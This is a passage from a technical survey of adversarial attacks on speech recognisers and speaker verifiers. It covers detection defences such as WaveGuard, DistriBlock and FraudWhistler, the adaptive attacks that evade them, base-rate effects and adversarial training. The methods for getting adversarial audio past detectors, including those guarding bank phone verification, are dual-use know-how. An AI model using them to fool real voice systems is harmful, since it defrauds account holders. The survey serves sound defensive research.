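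A third attack optimised one perturbation for both the full recording and its opening. When attacker and defender both cut the recording at halfway, the AUC fell to 0.61 measured by word errors and 0.52 by character errors. Moving the defender's cut to two thirds raised the AUC back to about 0.96. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed a random cut between 20% and 80% of the recording. They judged this version robust in all their tests, but its AUC measured by word errors was 0.89 against an attacker who had prepared for one cut, 0.80 for two cuts and 0.73 for five.

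Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, suspected that the attack was at fault. It had no limit on the size of the perturbation and still did not always succeed, which is a sign of a stuck attack. Their own attack solves

minimise L( C(x′), y ) + L( C(x′ₖ), yₖ )

where x′ is the perturbed recording, x′ₖ its opening part, y the target phrase and yₖ the beginning of that phrase, cut to the length of the transcript that the opening currently produces. It is important to take yₖ from the target and not from the current full transcript. The full transcript is still wrong while the attack is running, so matching it would set the two terms against each other.

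To deal with the random cut, the attack used cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% at the same time, and the results also held for cuts in between. Every adversarial example produced its target phrase and passed the detector. The median perturbation was 46 units on the 16-bit scale, about one decibel louder than the 41 units for an undefended recogniser.

The attacker can push both transcripts towards the target without differentiating the detector's comparison of them. Yang and colleagues had thought the non-differentiable check would make such an attack difficult. Cutting a recording also leaves the remaining samples unchanged, so the attacker can compute the gradient for the opening as usual. An alteration has to damage the audio more than cutting does to make fooling the classifier conflict with evading the detector.

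### WaveGuard and its five alterations

WaveGuard, by Hussain and colleagues, compares five ways of altering the whole recording. Quantisation rounds each sample to 6 bits, which leaves 64 levels about 1,024 units apart, and then converts it back. Resampling reduces the sampling rate from 16 kHz to 6 kHz and interpolates back to 16 kHz, which removes everything above 3 kHz. Filtering measures the average frequency in each frame, takes the median over the recording, and turns down frequencies above 1.5 times that median or below a tenth of it.

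Mel extraction–inversion converts the recording to a mel spectrogram and back. Converting it back requires estimating the exact frequencies and the phases, because the spectrogram stores neither. The software first undoes the logarithm and spreads each band's energy over the original frequency bins with an approximate inverse of the mel matrix. Many different spectra fit the same bands, so this step already changes the sound.

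Rebuilding a waveform from the spectrogram's magnitudes also requires phases. The Griffin–Lim algorithm, a common choice, starts with random phases and combines them with the known magnitudes to build a waveform. It then computes the spectrogram of that waveform, keeps the new phases, restores the known magnitudes, and repeats. The final recording sounds similar to the original but has different sample values.

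Hussain and colleagues found that the two estimates in this conversion distort the mel features enough to disrupt a perturbation, even though many recognisers compute mel features themselves. To survive, a perturbation has to change the mel spectrogram strongly, and they expect such a change to be audible because the mel spectrogram is modelled on human hearing.

Linear predictive coding (LPC) goes further and rebuilds the speech from a model of the vocal tract. It treats each sample as a weighted sum of the p samples before it, plus a remainder:

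x(n) = Σ aₖ · x(n − k) + e(n), summed over k = 1, …, p

The remainder e(n) represents the sound source (the pulses of the vocal cords or the hiss of air), and the weights aₖ describe how the throat and mouth shape it. For each 25-millisecond window, a linear regression finds the weights that minimise the average of e(n)². WaveGuard uses p = 20, so 20 weights describe the 400 samples in a window. It then discards e(n) and passes random noise through the filter defined by the weights. The speech loses its pitch and sounds whispered, but the vowels and consonants remain recognisable. A perturbation survives only if it changes the weights, which carry the phonetic content.

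### Results against attackers who ignore WaveGuard

Hussain and colleagues ran their tests on the first 100 recordings in the Common Voice test set. They attacked DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's method, and Lingvo with both the masked version of Qin and colleagues' attack and the version made to survive room echo. They also used a universal perturbation, a single signal that garbles the transcript of almost any recording it is added to.

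The AUC was 0.99 or 1.00 against the targeted attacks, except for quantisation against the room-proof attack, where it was 0.93. One of the published transcripts suggests why. Quantisation changed the attacker's phrase from "hey google cancel my medical appointment" to "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment", a difference of 6 edits in 43 characters, or 0.14. This is below the 0.26 threshold for quantisation on Lingvo, so the detector misses the attack, and most of the command remains intact.

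The universal perturbation was harder to detect. Mel inversion reached an AUC of 0.97 and the other alterations 0.91 or 0.92. This attack corrupts the transcript without targeting a particular new sentence, so the transcript changes less when the alteration weakens the perturbation. LPC classified 83% of these recordings correctly, and mel inversion 92%.

Hussain and colleagues chose the thresholds behind these figures using 50 other recordings and the same four attacks, so the figures don't measure how well a threshold works against a new attack. The false alarm rate is also uncertain. For the masked attack and the one by Carlini and Wagner, the detector caught nearly all examples without flagging any of the 100 clean recordings, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, enough refused commands to make a voice assistant annoying to use.

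Most of the extra computation comes from the second transcription. On an ordinary processor, DeepSpeech took an average of 2.54 seconds to transcribe each recording, while mel inversion took 0.57 seconds, LPC 0.78 and quantisation 0.001. If the system runs the two transcriptions in parallel, mel inversion delays the answer by about 22% and LPC by about 31%, but the system still does twice as much transcription.

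### An attacker who knows the alteration

To get past WaveGuard, the attacker needs the target phrase both before and after the alteration. Hussain and colleagues therefore ran

minimise L( C(x + δ), y ) + L( C(g(x + δ)), y ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

for 5,000 steps, with BPDA where the alteration has no usable gradient. After each success, they tightened the limit by a fifth. They started at 500 units and raised the starting limit to 1,000 and then 4,000 for the alterations that held. The table gives the average perturbation at which each detector's AUC fell below 0.5, and compares it with the 81 units that sufficed without a defence.

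| Alteration | AUC, Carlini and Wagner's attack | AUC, adaptive attack with a limit of 500 | Average perturbation that broke it | Multiple of the undefended figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | 92 | 1.1 |
| Quantisation | 0.99 | 0.11 | 215 | 2.7 |
| Resampling | 1.00 | 0.31 | 342 | 4.2 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2,167 | 27 |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 2,461 | 30 |

An AUC of 0.11 means that adversarial examples nearly always look less suspicious than clean speech. The attack makes the transcripts of the original and rounded audio both match the target, while rounding to 6 bits changes some transcripts of clean speech. A defender could flag recordings whose transcripts change too little, but the attacker could then aim for the amount of change typical of clean speech.

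Mel inversion and LPC made the attacker's two goals conflict. At a limit of 500, only 34% of the attacks on mel inversion and 43% of those on LPC produced the exact target phrase before the alteration, and none did after it. Doubling the limit to 1,000 lowered the AUC to 0.92 for mel inversion but only 0.77 for LPC. The perturbations that defeated them were loud, at about −15 dB relative to the speech for mel inversion and −17 dB for LPC, compared with −31 dB for a quiet room.

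*aaeCAPTCHA* (Hossen and Hei, 2022), a study that uses adversarial examples to keep bots from solving audio puzzles, summarises this as a requirement for a distortion above 2,000 to get past these two alterations. The experiment shows only that distortion of this size is enough for one particular attack, and a better attack might need less.

There are two reasons to take this possibility seriously. The first is that LPC would have looked unbreakable if Hussain and colleagues had stopped at their simpler attack. That attack used the identity function as the substitute gradient, and the detector caught every example even at a limit of 16,000. They succeeded only after writing a differentiable version of LPC, which let the attack work at about an eighth of that limit.

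Yang and colleagues had earlier attacked quantisation, on recordings from the same Common Voice test set, by allowing only perturbations in multiples of the rounding step of 256. This worked, but the perturbation was very loud, at −9.5 dB. Hussain and colleagues used BPDA instead and needed only −36.7 dB. The change in method made the attack 27 dB quieter, even though the rounding step was four times as coarse and the attack had to control two transcripts rather than one.

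Qin and colleagues hid their perturbation under louder sounds. The adaptive attack on mel inversion did not try to do this, so a perturbation of 2,461 may not have to be as noticeable as its size suggests. The LPC test fixed the random noise, so the attacker knew it exactly. If the defender used fresh noise for each recording, the attacker would have to average over many draws, and LPC might resist the attack better.

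### Two transcripts or two labels

Hussain and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of attacking transcription, since the whole transcription must now match the target for both the original and the altered audio. As evidence, they note that even simple alterations forced the attacker to use larger perturbations. When they scaled up perturbations made for the undefended recogniser to as much as 8,000 units, mel inversion and LPC still detected them with an AUC of 0.99.

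But temporal dependency also requires two transcripts to agree, and attackers needed only 12% more perturbation to beat it. They needed 14% more to beat filtering. If matching two sequences were the main difficulty, both detectors should have been much harder to beat. They differ from mel inversion and LPC in how much of the recording they discard and replace. The length of the output probably adds to the difficulty, but less than the explanation suggests.

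For a recogniser of ten command words, the argument favours the attacker. Each output is a single label, so the attacker only needs the labels before and after the alteration to match. Even if the alteration sent an adversarial example to one of the ten classes at random, the labels would match one time in ten. The distance d also has only two possible values, same or different, so there is no threshold to adjust unless the detector compares the model's scores instead.

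Temporal dependency doesn't help with one-second commands. Yang and colleagues left them out of their detection tests because such short recordings have little structure over time, and half of the word "stop" may not be a word. They did, however, test quantisation on a command classifier. A genetic algorithm, which searches for perturbations by trial and error, fooled the classifier 84% of the time with changes limited to 5 units. Rounding the audio to multiples of 256 cut the attack's success rate to 2.1% and lowered accuracy on clean commands only from 89.2% to 89.0%. A detector that compared the labels before and after rounding would therefore have caught nearly all of these attacks. But the attacker didn't know about the rounding and used a perturbation about fifty times smaller than the rounding step. Yang and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks only on transcription.

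Mel inversion may also be weaker for such a classifier. If the classifier takes a mel spectrogram as its input, an ideal inversion would return a recording with the same spectrogram, including the perturbation. The defence then depends entirely on reconstruction errors. Those errors were large enough to disturb a transcript in which dozens of characters had to be right, but they may not change a single label chosen from ten.

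### Later attacks

Later attacks have evaded WaveGuard without taking gradients through mel inversion or LPC. The attack in *Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2021) finds the parts of a recording that louder sounds mask and either raises them to the limit of audibility or deletes them. It needs no access to the recogniser and does not target a particular phrase. On DeepSpeech, it caused at least one error in 84% to 90% of recordings, depending on the version, with word error rates of about 40%. WaveGuard's AUC against it was between 0.52 and 0.56, little better than chance. Wu and Rajan do not specify which of WaveGuard's five alterations they used, so these AUCs may not apply to mel inversion.

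Wu and Rajan also tested WaveGuard on the attack by Carlini and Wagner and found an AUC of 0.67, compared with the 0.99 or 1.00 that Hussain and colleagues had found. Wu and Rajan's target phrases were the garbled transcripts from their own attack, which were fairly close to the true sentences, while Hussain and colleagues used unrelated phrases such as "hey google". The choice of target probably explains much of the gap, because even if the alteration restores the true sentence perfectly, the CER is only as large as the distance between that sentence and the target.

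Attackers can evade any detector that compares transcripts by changing only a few characters. If altering the audio undoes an attack that changed "turn it on" to "turn it off", the character error rate (CER) between the two transcripts is at most 0.18, below WaveGuard's lowest threshold of 0.26. The attack therefore goes undetected even though the perturbation does not survive. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these small changes, but it would also flag more clean speech, because altering the audio can change its transcript too. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), which rebuilds speech from mel spectrograms with a neural network, reports that the word error rate on clean recordings rises from 12.7% to 17.6%.

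Newer attacks avoid adding noise. The feature-based attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* left Whisper with a word error rate of 75% on English recordings. One of WaveGuard's alterations lowered this only to 57%, although it lowered the rate for ordinary PGD from 61% to 15%. These rates measure errors against the true text, not the difference between the transcripts before and after the alteration, so a detector might still raise an alarm if both transcripts are wrong in different ways. *ClearMask* (2025) found similar persistence when altering a speaker's recordings, also without adding noise, to prevent voice cloning. Four of WaveGuard's alterations, including mel inversion, failed to restore the original voice.

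## Detection from scores, embeddings and output distributions

A detector can use the numbers a model computes before it outputs a transcript or label. A speech recogniser assigns a probability to every character or word it could output, and a speaker verifier calculates how similar two voices are before it accepts or rejects the speaker. These scores can shift noticeably while the final answer stays the same, so a detector that reads them can pick up disturbances that a comparison of transcripts or labels would miss.

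### Uncertainty in a transcriber's output

A transcriber works through speech in short time steps. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary (a character, a piece of a word or a unit of sound) a probability p(i), and these probabilities add up to 1. Entropy measures how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ p(i) · log p(i), summed over all tokens i

With 95 tokens and natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.10 if one token has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest equally. It is 0.69 if two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, and reaches its maximum of 4.55 if all 95 are equally likely.

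Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, expected attacks to leave a recogniser less certain. They tested this on a small recogniser for sequences of spoken digits, whose network assigns probabilities to 95 sound states at each step. They scored each recording by the highest entropy of these probabilities at any step. To set a threshold without needing adversarial examples, they fitted a normal distribution to the scores of 1,000 ordinary recordings and flagged any new recording whose score was improbable under it.

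The attack used PGD to make the recogniser output other digits. The detector's AUC was 0.989 at a perturbation budget of 0.05 and 0.997 at 0.02, so the smaller perturbations were no harder to detect. However, both budgets are large. On the −1 to 1 scale that Däubener and colleagues probably used, they equal about 1,638 and 655 units in 16-bit audio, above the 500 that Hussain and colleagues found perceptible.

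Däubener and colleagues also tried networks that estimate uncertainty, such as an ensemble of five networks and a dropout network, which randomly switches off neurons on each run. These produce several predictions for the same recording, so a detector can measure how much the predictions differ. One such measure reached an AUC of 0.993 with the ensemble but 0.498, no better than chance, with the dropout network. Entropy worked with every network, including the ordinary one, so the extra predictions improved detection little.

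*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) extended the idea to seven full-vocabulary recognisers in English, German, Italian and Mandarin. At each time step, it computes the output distribution's entropy, its highest, lowest and median probabilities, and two distances between that distribution and the next. The distances matter because ordinary speech changes gradually from step to step, and added noise may make the distributions jump. Taking the mean, median, minimum or maximum of each measure over the recording gives 24 scores, and each can have its own normal distribution and threshold.

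The median probability, averaged over the recording, worked best. In a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, the token with the median probability is almost never the one the person said, so the median may show how much probability the model gives to irrelevant tokens. Pizarro and colleagues say they don't yet understand why it works so well.

This score separated Carlini and Wagner's attack from clean speech with an average AUC of 0.989, and from noisy speech with an average of 0.970. Temporal dependency reached 0.953 and 0.933 in the same tests. The detector added about 20 milliseconds per recording on a data-centre graphics processor.

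These AUCs look better than the detector's performance at a fixed threshold. Pizarro and colleagues chose thresholds to keep false alarms at or below 1% where possible. On equal numbers of targeted attacks and ordinary recordings, the detector then classified 91.6% correctly with about 1% false alarms, so it caught about 84% of the attacks (2 × 91.6 − 99). The same calculation gives about 64% for the weakest of the seven recognisers.

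Untargeted attacks were much harder to detect. When Pizarro and colleagues required the detector to catch at least half of them, it also flagged an average of 49% of ordinary recordings. A small neural network that used all the measures flagged 15%. The hardest attack to detect, with an average AUC of 0.60, was a genetic attack that changed only 18% to 44% of the words. Lan and colleagues rate defences that don't depend on any particular attack as the most general, because in theory they can resist all attacks. Pizarro and colleagues' detector belongs to this group because it learns only from ordinary speech, but it did well only against attacks that leave the recogniser uncertain.

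### An attacker who imitates ordinary uncertainty

To test an attacker who knows the detector, Pizarro and colleagues added its score to the attack's objective and minimised

(1 − α) · (loss of the original attack) + α · | s(x + δ) − s̄ |

where s is the detector's score, s̄ its average on ordinary speech and α = 0.3. They started from recordings that already fooled the recogniser and ran 1,000 more steps. Nearly all the recordings still produced the attacker's sentence, and the detector's accuracy fell to 45%, slightly worse than guessing. Combining up to nine scores by majority vote raised it to at most 60%.

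Evading detection made the perturbation louder. Pizarro and colleagues argue that an attacker must either stay detectable or become noisy, but an appendix to their study weakens that claim. It describes a second attack that increases α by 20% after each success. The table shows how many decibels each perturbation's peak lies below the peak of the speech, so higher figures mean quieter perturbations. On this scale, the noise of a quiet room would be at about 31 dB.

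| Recogniser | Original attack | First adaptive attack | Attack with rising α | Detector's AUC against rising α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 45 dB | 18 dB | 27 dB | 0.47 |
| LSTM, English | 33 dB | 14 dB | 24 dB | 0.53 |
| LSTM with language model, English | 36 dB | 17 dB | 30 dB | 0.74 |
| wav2vec, Mandarin | 31 dB | 5 dB | 21 dB | 0.91 |
| wav2vec, German | 51 dB | 11 dB | 34 dB | 0.67 |
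| Transformer, Mandarin | 49 dB | 9 dB | 25 dB | 0.79 |
| Transformer, English | 54 dB | 16 dB | 35 dB | 0.98 |

On the first two recognisers, the second attack reduced the detector to chance with a perturbation 9 or 10 dB quieter than the first attack needed, so the noise in the first attack was partly due to its settings. The second attack was much less effective on the English transformer, and the reason is not clear from the table.

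To catch the noisy examples, Pizarro and colleagues added a second check that removes noise from the recording and compares the transcripts from before and after, as WaveGuard does. It classified about 92% of clean recordings and adaptive examples correctly, but the attack was not designed to evade this filter. The defence still needs to be tested against an attack that targets both checks, and attackers needed little extra perturbation to beat WaveGuard's own filter.

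Entropy is probably a weaker signal for a single-command classifier than for a transcriber. An attack on a transcriber has to make dozens of distributions per recording look normal, while a command classifier gives only one. PGD can also keep raising the wrong word's score after the decision has changed, so it often produces a confident, low-entropy wrong answer even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

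### Masking a voice and measuring the change in score

A speaker verifier outputs one similarity score rather than a series of distributions. An impostor and the real customer can both score 0.8, so the detector has to alter the recording and measure how much the score changes.

The learnable mask detector in *LMD* (2022) does this by deleting parts of the spectrogram. A neural network decides which parts. Its training has two goals: to delete as many time–frequency bins as possible, and to keep the verifier's score on genuine speech almost unchanged. The network therefore learns to keep the few bins that identify the speaker. At test time, the detector rebuilds the audio from the remaining bins and computes

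d(x) = | s(x) − s(x after masking) |

Deleting the bins should change the score only slightly for genuine speech, because those bins carry little information about the speaker. An adversarial perturbation probably lies partly in those bins, so deleting them disturbs it and changes the score a lot. The network trains only on genuine recordings, but it is tuned to one verifier.

An attacker might evade this defense by confining the perturbation to the bins that the network keeps, since masking would then remove only speech that hardly affects the score. An attacker with the network's parameters can calculate how a change to the recording will alter the mask. Experiments are needed to determine whether a perturbation confined to the kept bins can succeed while staying quiet.

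The mask diffusion detector hides part of the mel spectrogram and uses a diffusion model to fill in the gaps. The reconstruction follows the patterns of ordinary speech, so it tends not to reproduce the perturbation, and the verification score changes. Bai and colleagues, citing the detector's own study, report that with 10% of the spectrogram masked, it caught 94.1% of examples from a 50-step L2 PGD attack at a 1% false alarm rate. The attack did not target the detector. They also note that the reconstructed speech is often too distorted for verification. Using it in place of the original gives an EER of 18% under this attack.

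### FraudWhistler

In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) alter the recording in several ways at once. They first compared 15 distortions on ECAPA-TDNN, whose similarity scores run from −1 to 1. They measured how much more each distortion lowered the score of an adversarial example than that of a genuine recording, then repeated the measurement with an attacker who knew about the distortion.

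White noise gave the largest gap, 0.68, which fell to 0.59 against the informed attacker. With rounding of the samples, the gap fell from 0.61 to 0.24. With smoothing, it fell from 0.43 to −0.20, so the attacker had made the adversarial examples more stable than genuine speech. Rebuilding the audio from a mel spectrogram with Griffin–Lim remained effective, as it did in WaveGuard, but Wang and colleagues rejected it because it added about 295 times the normal running time.

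FraudWhistler uses six of the distortions: white noise, rounding, compression, echo, and the removal of random stretches of time or random frequencies. It applies noise and rounding at two strengths each, making eight altered copies, and subtracts the original recording's score from each copy's score. It also computes the variance, range, mean and maximum of the eight differences, and compares the results for the two strengths of noise and of rounding. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around these numbers for genuine speech and flags any recording that falls outside it. Wang and colleagues trained it on 700 genuine recordings and no attacks.

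The published headline is 98.7% accuracy on adversarial examples, but this figure also counts attacks that failed to fool the speaker model in the first place. Detection rates were lower:

| Task | Attacks detected | Genuine recordings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a claimed identity | 87.8% | 5.7% |
| Picking a speaker from a fixed group | 86.2% | 5.7% |
| Picking a speaker or answering "none of them" | 94.0% | 7.3% |

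Without the detector, the systems rejected at most 0.3% of the same genuine recordings. The test included only 300 genuine recordings, so the 5.7% for verification represents 17 recordings, and the true rate could easily be 3% or 9%.

The detector depends heavily on continuous scores. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the final decisions, it rejected 69% of genuine recordings in verification. The distortions include noise almost as strong as the voice, which can change a decision about a genuine speaker. Without scores, the detector cannot distinguish a small change from a large one.

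Wang and colleagues report 3.4 milliseconds of extra computing, compared with 179 for the speaker model. Their breakdown lists only the distortions and the final decision, but the speaker model also has to score eight more recordings. That would take about 1.4 seconds if it processed them one after another, or less if it processed them together.

Wang and colleagues' adaptive attack tries to make the original and every distorted copy match the target speaker, using BPDA to handle the rounding and EOT to handle the random distortions. It succeeded about 75% of the time once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 15 dB, the level at which speech has about 30 times the power of the perturbation. They also asked 31 volunteers to pick out adversarial recordings. As the perturbation budget grew, the volunteers got better and the detector got worse, and the accuracies of the two met at 84%. Wang and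 colleagues call this the worst case because people would notice anything louder. But nobody is listening on a bank's automated phone line, so the detector's accuracy there can fall well below 84%.

A better attack may also need less noise, because this one targeted the speaker's identity in every copy rather than the detector's decision boundary. The published algorithm also adds the perturbation after the distortion, while the formula in the main text adds it before. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments followed the algorithm, the attack was optimised against something other than the deployed defence.

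### The score shift caused by a purifier

Bai and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether a purifier can serve as a detector. They compared the verifier's scores before and after purification and raised an alarm if the difference exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that 1% of clean recordings caused false alarms, then tested the detector on the same 50-step L2 PGD attack.

| What altered the recording | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms |
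|---|---|
| PnP-Diff, learned noise | 96.6% |
| SpeechTokenizer, a neural audio codec | 95.95% |
| AudioPure, a diffusion purifier | 94.75% |
| Plain random noise | 94.55% |
| PnP-Gaussian, learned noise in a simpler form | 93.4% |

The differences are small, and random noise comes within about two percentage points of the best method. SpeechTokenizer ranks second in the table, although its EER on purified attacks is more than twice that of random noise. A mediocre purifier can still be a good detector because detection only requires the score to move, while purification requires it to move to the right value.

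The attack targeted only the verifier, not the purifier. An attacker who knew about the purifier would try to get the same score before and after purification, as the attacks on WaveGuard did with transcripts.

### When attacks are rare

A detection rate of 96.6% with 1% false alarms sounds excellent, but most recordings that a deployed system receives are probably not attacks. Suppose that one in 10,000 is. Among a million recordings, there are then 100 attacks, and the detector catches about 97 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 ordinary recordings, or 9,999. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general,

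share of real alarms = dπ / ( dπ + f(1 − π) )

where d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and π the share of recordings that are attacks. The next table applies this to the best result from Bai and colleagues and to FraudWhistler's figures for verification.

| Share of recordings that are attacks | Real alarms at 96.6% detection, 1% false alarms | Real alarms at 87.8% detection, 5.7% false alarms |
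|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.96% | 0.15% |

The AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. Confirming such a rate takes about 30,000 ordinary recordings with no false alarms, but DistriBlock was tested on only 100 and FraudWhistler on 300.

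A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful, since it misses only three or four of the 100 attacks. Its usefulness depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. If a voice assistant responds to an alarm by asking the user to repeat the command, someone who gives 20 commands a day has to repeat one about every five days at a 1% false alarm rate, and more than one a day at 5.7%. Many people would tolerate 1% but switch the feature off at 5.7%. Even 1% may be too high for a driver, or for a caller whose bank locks the account after an alarm.

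Repeating the command also provides a second test. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a 1% rate, only one ordinary user in 10,000 would fail twice in a row, and two consecutive alarms would raise the chance of a real attack from under 1% to about 48%. But false alarms are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same person repeats the command in the same room with the same microphone. For example, a caller on a noisy street might fail every time.

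But asking for a repeat also gives the attacker another chance. If each attempt has a 3.4% chance of getting past the detector, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give the attacker a 50% chance of getting past it at least once. A system that asks users to repeat themselves therefore needs to limit the number of attempts, or ask for a password after the second alarm.

### Why a strong detector implies a strong classifier

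Tramèr (2022) showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejecting a suspicious recording is, in principle, not much easier than labelling it correctly. He proved that a detector robust up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2.

A hypothetical system D either rejects a recording or labels it. It accepts a clean recording x and correctly labels it y. An attacker who changes x by at most ε can only make D reject the result or label it y. We can use D to build a classifier that never rejects a recording. Given a recording z, this classifier searches all recordings within ε/2 of z for one that D accepts, and returns D's label for it.

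If z is an adversarial version of x with a perturbation of at most ε/2, the search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and D accepts it. If the search finds a different recording w, then w is also within ε/2 of z, and so within ε of x. Since D accepts w, the label of w must be y. The new classifier is therefore right on every recording for which D was robust.

No one could run this search exhaustively, because with a range of 33 units either way, each of the 16,000 samples in one second of audio can take 67 values, which gives more than 10^29,000 candidates. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector that works where no practical classifier does, but it limits what detection can gain, apart from computing time, to a factor of two in perturbation size, or 6 dB.

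This makes the proof a useful check on very strong claims. Suppose the 96.6% result held against every attack within the L2 budget of 6,400, with the purifier's random noise held fixed. The system could then fail on at most about 5.7% of recordings: 3.4% missed attacks, 1% false alarms and 1.25% ordinary verifier errors. The proof would imply that a verifier exists that never rejects a recording as suspicious and is right at least 94% of the time under any attack up to 3,200. The undefended verifier's EER under the 50-step attack at 6,400 is 75.75%.

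Bai and colleagues don't claim that their detection rate holds against every attack. If a study does claim this, its attacks were probably too weak, unless it can also explain why such a robust classifier should exist.

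## Adversarial training

Tramèr's proof derives a robust classifier from a robust detector, but the search it needs is far too long to run. Adversarial training tries to build a robust classifier directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated its min–max objective for any set S of allowed perturbations:

minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ in S ]

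Here θ is the model's weights, E is an average over the labelled data, and S usually contains every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. ρ(θ) is the average loss after the worst allowed change to each input. If it is close to zero, hardly any input has a perturbation in S that fools the model, so no attack restricted to S can succeed often.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this approximation by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several small images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss. They conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will not find perturbations with much higher loss. Their images have 784 or 3,072 values, while one second of speech sampled at 16 kHz has 16,000, so the finding may hold less well for audio.

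### One training step

Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, trained a small network to tell 251 speakers apart. They used batches of 128 recordings, half of them adversarial, and an L∞ budget of 0.002. One training step looks like this:

1. Draw 128 labelled recordings and leave 64 of them unaltered.
2. Attack the other 64 with ten L∞ PGD steps, keeping the weights fixed.
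3. Run all 128 recordings through the network with their true speaker labels and average the losses, giving the clean and adversarial halves equal weight.
4. Update the weights once to reduce that average, then discard the adversarial examples.

The next batch needs new adversarial examples because the weights have changed. Training on a fixed set would mainly teach the model to resist those particular perturbations, and an attacker could compute others.

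The update in step 4 treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses when δ is the exact maximiser. PGD only approximates the maximiser, and if the inner attack is too weak, the update can make the model resist that attack without making it robust to stronger ones.

### What the inner attack costs

Ordinary training needs one gradient computation on a full batch per step. In the example, ten attack steps on half the batch require the equivalent of five, and the weight update requires one more, so training takes about six times as much computation. Attacking the whole batch would take eleven times as much. The attack doesn't need gradients for the weights, so an efficient program can save up to about a third of the computation in each attack step. Jati and colleagues say they didn't have the compute for more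 than ten steps, even for a network with only 219,000 parameters.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an inner attack that needs less computation because it takes a single step, δ = ε · sign(∇L). The total is two units if the defender attacks the whole batch. Models trained this way used to fail against PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that starting the step from a random perturbation largely fixed the problem. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, with the same general speed-ups applied to every method.

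| Inner attack in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 85.2% | 0% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 2ε | 86.1% | 0% | 12 min |
| "Free" training | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 min |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

"Free" training repeats each batch several times and uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. Wong and colleagues describe random-start FGSM training as being as effective as PGD training, but when both use the same speed-ups, PGD training is 4.6 points more robust and takes nearly six times as long.

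The two rows with 0% show catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the single-step attack but remains fully vulnerable to PGD. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, so anyone using FGSM has to test the model with PGD during training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) showed that a random start doesn't prevent the failure at larger budgets. It attributes the benefit of a random start to smaller perturbations on average, for which a single straight step is a better approximation. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several later remedies, such as starting from perturbations saved in earlier passes through the data, but describes the cause as still poorly explained. All these results are for images.

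### Choosing how much clean accuracy to give up

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. The first is the share of inputs that it gets wrong anyway. The second is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to push them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

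minimise the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x + δ)) over all δ in S ]

The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second, weighted by 1/λ, penalises any difference between the outputs before and after the attack. The inner attack starts from slight random noise because at δ = 0 the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it further to 5 was a much worse trade-off, adding 6.0 points of robust accuracy but lowering clean accuracy by 5.3 points. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only about a quarter of a point over the same range, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the easier task. A ten-word command recogniser might behave more like the digit classifier, and a system that separates hundreds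 of similar voices more like the CIFAR-10 classifier, but this is an untested guess.

The second term doesn't use labels. A developer could therefore apply it to unlabelled speech, which is much easier to collect than labelled speech.

Zhang and colleagues also built an artificial example in which a classifier must lose some accuracy to become robust. Two classes alternate along a line in bands as narrow as the perturbation budget. An attacker can always fool the classifier that makes no errors on clean inputs, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half of the time, with or without an attack. Deepfake detection may come close to this case. If the traces of synthesis are fainter than the perturbation the attacker may add, a robust detector has to stop relying on them, even though they are useful on ordinary recordings.

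### Choices that audio forces

A developer can add the training perturbation to the waveform or the spectrogram. Perturbing the spectrogram is simpler, because software written for images works unchanged and the inner loop skips feature extraction. But an attacker who sends audio can't set the spectrogram's values independently. Neighbouring frames share samples, so many altered spectrograms don't match any possible recording, and part of the training goes toward resisting attacks that cannot occur.

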